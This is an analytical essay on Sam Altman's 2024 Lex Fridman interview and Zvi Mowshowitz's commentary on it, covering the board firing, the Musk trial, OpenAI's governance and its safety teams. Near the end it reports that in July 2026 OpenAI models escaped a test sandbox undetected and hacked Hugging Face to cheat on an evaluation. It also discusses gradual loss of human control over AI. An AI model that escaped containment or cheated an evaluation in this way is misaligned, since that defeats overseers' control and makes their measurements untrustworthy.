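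*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said there had been "misunderstandings". He also said he had not been aware of some of the specific accusations, which is plausible given that Sutskever had kept the memo from him and the board had fired him without hearing his side. His denial is about intent, so it and the directors' charge could both be true. A chief executive can fail to give a board information it needs without meaning to deceive it, and the board will find it just as hard to oversee the company.

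The trial evidence also lends a little more support to Mowshowitz's reading of "What did Ilya see?" Wang reports that Sutskever testified that he was concerned Altman's behaviour was not conducive to developing AI safely, and several of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety reviews. Sutskever may well have been worried about safety, but because of how Altman ran the company. No witness described a frightening discovery in the laboratory. Still, a dispute over honesty about safety reviews is partly a dispute about safety, and Mowshowitz's posts on the firing separated honesty from safety more sharply than this evidence supports.

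### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that he had accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. The statute of limitations barred both claims. Fortune (2026) reports that it gave him three years to sue and that the jury did not rule on the merits.

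The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" about when Musk should have sued (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said he would appeal and called her a "terrible activist Oakland judge" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The verdict therefore didn't settle whether Altman had been candid. The jurors heard a great deal about his honesty, but they didn't have to decide whether they believed him. Even a ruling on the merits would have been about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and Altman could have won on that point without having been candid with the directors who fired him.

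## Control of the company and control of AGI

Firing Altman was the only real remedy available to the directors who accused him of keeping things from them, and it failed within five days. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he talks about that failure more openly than about any other part of the crisis. He and Fridman then discuss whether any one person or company should control AGI, and whether people will control it at all.

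### Boards that answer to nobody

Fridman asked whether the old board had too much power. Altman thinks boards should have a lot of power, but he was bothered by nonprofit boards' lack of accountability. Directors at most companies answer to shareholders, but a nonprofit has none, so unless other rules are in place, its directors "don't really answer to anyone but themselves". Altman saw some good in that, but he wanted OpenAI's board to answer "to the world as a whole", as far as practical.

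Mowshowitz agreed with the diagnosis and called it "a fundamentally unsolved problem", because someone has to have the final say. He responded to Altman's wish with a joke about "WorldCoin elections", which he would not recommend. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to check that each is a separate person, so in principle it could give everyone on earth one vote. The joke has a point, because Altman did not say who could speak for the world or how the world could remove a director.

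Both men exaggerate how free the old directors were. The directors owed legal duties to OpenAI's charitable mission, and state attorneys general supervise charities. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the company's later changes, describes this supervision as part of the old structure. But such supervision works too slowly to have helped over a weekend. In November 2023 the directors gave way when employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them, though neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote on the board.

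### The firing that didn't work

Late in the interview, Fridman pointed out that whoever builds AGI first will get a lot of power, and asked whether Altman trusted himself with it. Altman replied that neither he nor anyone else should have total control over OpenAI or AGI. He then volunteered that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". He admitted that it was now harder to look Fridman in the eye and say that the board could just fire him.

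Mowshowitz had argued in November 2023 that the board's only real power was hiring and firing the chief executive. Altman now concedes that this power failed. Mowshowitz gives the concession half a sentence, writing that Altman "admits the incident makes his case harder to make". He neither quotes nor judges the words "governance failure", and he spends longer on Altman's refusal to use capital letters on Twitter. He hurries past a plain admission that supports much of what he already believed, even though he built a serious charge on an ambiguous remark in his first entry.

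Altman also told Fridman that he had never wanted super-voting control, in which a founder's shares carry enough extra votes to outvote the other owners. His 2026 testimony is consistent with this. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he told the jury he had been "extremely uncomfortable" in 2017 when Musk insisted on complete control of a proposed for-profit arm. Altman recalled that when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died, Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children.

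Altman was testifying against Musk, who was suing him, and he could object to Musk's control without giving up his own. The board crisis had also shown that he didn't need special shares. He had no direct stake in OpenAI, but the loyalty of its staff and Microsoft's backing were enough to overturn a board vote.

### Who can remove Altman now

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It dropped that plan during long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. These rights come from a special class of share, Class N. Aguilar and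 Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the nonprofit could therefore sell its whole 26% stake and still control the company's board.

Removing Altman could now take two steps. The company's directors can dismiss him as chief executive. If they refuse, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can replace them with directors who will.

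Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and only the Foundation can fill the empty seats. If the Foundation still held 26% of the votes and opposed a removal, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes to succeed. The power is therefore hard to use, but it moves OpenAI slightly towards the ordinary accountability Altman described to Fridman. Not For Private Gain objects to it because investors could use it against directors who care more about the mission than about returns.

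The bigger difficulty is that the two boards have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by campaigners, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both, including Altman. If the company's directors declined to dismiss him, the Foundation's board could replace them, but most of its members are those same directors. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026 and who observes the company's board without a vote.

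Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman is the obvious counterexample, but its outcome tends to support Weissman.

The old board lost because employees threatened to leave and an investor offered to hire them, and none of these rules prevents that from happening again. Directors who wanted to remove Altman would need a successor the staff would accept, which a legal agreement can't provide.

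The new arrangement adds some outside accountability. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. Members of one of its committees must also be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, so OpenAI's directors now answer indirectly to the public of those two states. This is more public accountability than the directors had in practice in 2023, but it extends to only a small part of the world's population.

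### Who decides about AGI

Altman told Fridman that no company should be making these decisions and that governments needed to put "rules of the road in place". He expected people such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to accuse him of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect OpenAI from competitors. He denied this and said he was willing to be misunderstood. Mowshowitz reports the call for rules without assessing it, adding only that final responsibility has to rest somewhere and must stay with humans.

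Altman has kept to this position in public. In an April 2026 blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, he called for changes to laws and norms to be decided democratically, though he expected this to be "messy and slower than we'd like". Revell's *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (2026) reports that he welcomed a federal safety framework in September.

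Altman has the main say over whether OpenAI's models are safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, explains that an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The Foundation's safety committee can overrule that decision and halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk limits. On safety matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

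On paper this is a strong check on one man's judgement, but outsiders can't easily tell how strong it is in practice. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it doesn't have to make much public.

### Reactors, coal plants and films

In the Lex Fridman interview, Altman first talks about theatrical risk while discussing nuclear power. He thinks it's a shame that the industry ground to a halt, agrees when Fridman suggests mass hysteria as the reason, and worries that the same will happen to AI. He says that some things will go "theatrically wrong" with AI, and that there is a nonzero chance someone eventually shoots him.

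When Fridman asks how to make AI less theatrical, Altman says that air pollution has killed many more people than nuclear reactors have, yet most people would worry more about living next to a reactor than a coal plant. He thinks people give too much weight to dangers that would make "a good climax scene of a movie" and too little to those that do a lot of harm slowly.

Nearly half an hour later, Fridman asks Altman whether he is afraid of losing control of AGI itself. Altman says it isn't his top worry at the moment, though he has worried about it more in the past and may again. According to Platformer, he once described AI as perhaps "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Fridman then suggests that an AI can't yet very easily "escape the box" and connect to the internet. "That's a theatrical risk," Altman replies. He says that many very smart, well-meaning safety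 researchers got "super-hung up on this one problem" without making much progress, and that this pushed other serious risks out of the discussion.

Together the two passages imply that people have probably overrated the danger of an AI breaking out, at the expense of other dangers, because people overrate dangers that would suit a film. The comparison with reactors can't support this. Researchers can show whether reactors or air pollution has been worse because they have estimated the deaths from each, but nobody has comparable figures for AI systems getting out of control. A danger's drama may explain why people misjudge it, once other evidence has shown that they do, but the drama isn't itself evidence of misjudgment. A nuclear war, for example, would also suit a film, and it could kill more people in a day than reactor accidents ever have.

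Past deaths are also a poor guide to a disaster that might happen only once. And if researchers have made little progress on a serious problem, that is at least as good a reason to do more work on it as to do less. Altman may still be right that talk of escape crowded out other subjects, but he gives no evidence that it did.

### Losing control slowly

Mowshowitz described the phrase as "a tactic to dismiss potential loss of human control", but he agreed with part of what Altman was saying. He thought people were investing too little in preventing loss of control through competition, which could happen without bad actors and would look far less theatrical. The notes don't explain how this would happen, but one company could hand decisions to AI systems because they are faster and cheaper, and its competitors could do the same to keep up. Eventually, even without any AI rebelling, no company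 could take the decisions back without going out of business.

This partial agreement weakens Altman's answer more than the complaint about tactics does. If people neglect slow, undramatic harms, then slow, undramatic loss of control should be high on Altman's own list. Instead, he treats the film version as the whole subject. Soon after the comparison with air pollution, he said that competition could lead to an arms race and that this made him nervous, but he didn't connect the arms race with gradually losing control.

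In other respects Mowshowitz is hard on Altman. He reports Altman as calling loss of control in general a theatrical risk, but Fridman had brought up the example of an AI escaping the box, and Altman's "that" most naturally refers to this example. Altman did invite the wider reading, because the "one problem" he says preoccupied researchers must be broader than escape.

Altman also said that the problem was "super hard", that OpenAI had great people working on it, and that he was happy other researchers concentrated on it. Mowshowitz reports most of this but misapplies "super hard", writing that Altman said people must work super hard on the problem. Calling these remarks a "tactic" is a guess about Altman's motives that the transcript can't confirm, because he might have said the same things whether he meant them or wanted to soften a dismissal of the danger.

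### Safety as the whole company's work

Altman told Fridman it would be good to write down how a model should behave, publish it and take comments, so that people could tell a bug from a policy they disliked. He thought the document would have to go beyond general principles and state that when a user asks for X, the model should respond with Y. Mowshowitz wrote "Bravo", and added that writing it down makes a company "even more blameworthy".

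OpenAI published a first draft of such a document, the Model Spec, about seven weeks after the interview came out. It combined general rules with sample requests and preferred replies, and OpenAI asked the public for comments. This is close to what Altman had described, though publishing a standard doesn't guarantee that models will meet it.

His other statement has held up less well. He said safety would at some point be "mostly what we think about, the whole company", and that it was "not like you have one safety team". At the time, OpenAI did have a team for the hardest part of the problem, which was controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led this Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to do this within four years. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had when it made the promise. Two months after the interview,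 both leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its members across the company.

Mowshowitz discussed the departures in *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, a May 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. By his summary, Leike had said publicly that new products had taken priority over safety for years and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Mowshowitz also cited a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for only a fraction of the promised 20%. He thought the promise was modest to begin with, because he expected OpenAI to have ten times as much computing power within two years.

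Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Mowshowitz called the reply "extremely graceful" but said that it put Altman "on the hook for doing it". Mowshowitz had been "mostly happy" with the interview two months earlier, but now he would assume, until he saw evidence to the contrary, that OpenAI was functionally an ordinary for-profit business that did not take safety seriously.

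Altman had said that safety should not be one team's job, so dissolving the team doesn't in itself contradict him. Refusing the team computing power is stronger evidence of a contradiction, because a company that is making safety everyone's work has no obvious reason to deny resources to the people already doing it. Later changes are ambiguous in the same way. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved that team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". *OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety-focused teams that OpenAI has dissolved since 2024.

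In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

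Outsiders can't tell who is right without the investigation's findings. But the researchers also feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If it had, the whole company would find it harder to think about safety in the way Altman described, even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing the researchers.

### Out of the box

Something very like Fridman's example happened in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation, Fortune reported. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a swarm of agents got out undetected and coordinated the attack, and California's attorney general is investigating.

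Altman had not ruled this out. Fridman had asked about the situation in March 2024, and when he asked whether people could be surprised, Altman answered, "For sure." The episode did not end human control over AI either. But little more than two years after the interview, OpenAI's own models did what Altman had called a theatrical risk, and they did it to cheat on a test.

Altman's public statements had already begun to change. *AI's Three Dark Paths*, a personal newsletter by Gomez, attributes to him a scenario in which AI never turns against anyone but becomes so embedded in society that people can't manage without it. In one example, a president follows an AI system's advice in a crisis because no human team can match it. This second-hand account may not give Altman's exact words, but the scenario is close to the undramatic loss of control that Mowshowitz thought people were neglecting.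 According to Axios' *Sam Altman on the promise and peril of AI* (2025), Altman said in November 2025 that AI "could go really wrong" and that he hoped good AI would counteract the bad.

By September 2026, Altman was warning more strongly about loss of control. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a post in which he named two ways AI could go very badly. People could lose control of it, which he called "unacceptable", or it could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. He wanted safety techniques to "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities". The post is consistent with his telling Fridman that loss of control might become his top worry again, but he was no longer treating the subject as a distraction.

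Altman was also under pressure. The post came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and days after a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports him as saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development. He would be the first to have to make that decision. If he got it wrong, the decision would fall to the safety committee and to two boards on which he sits.
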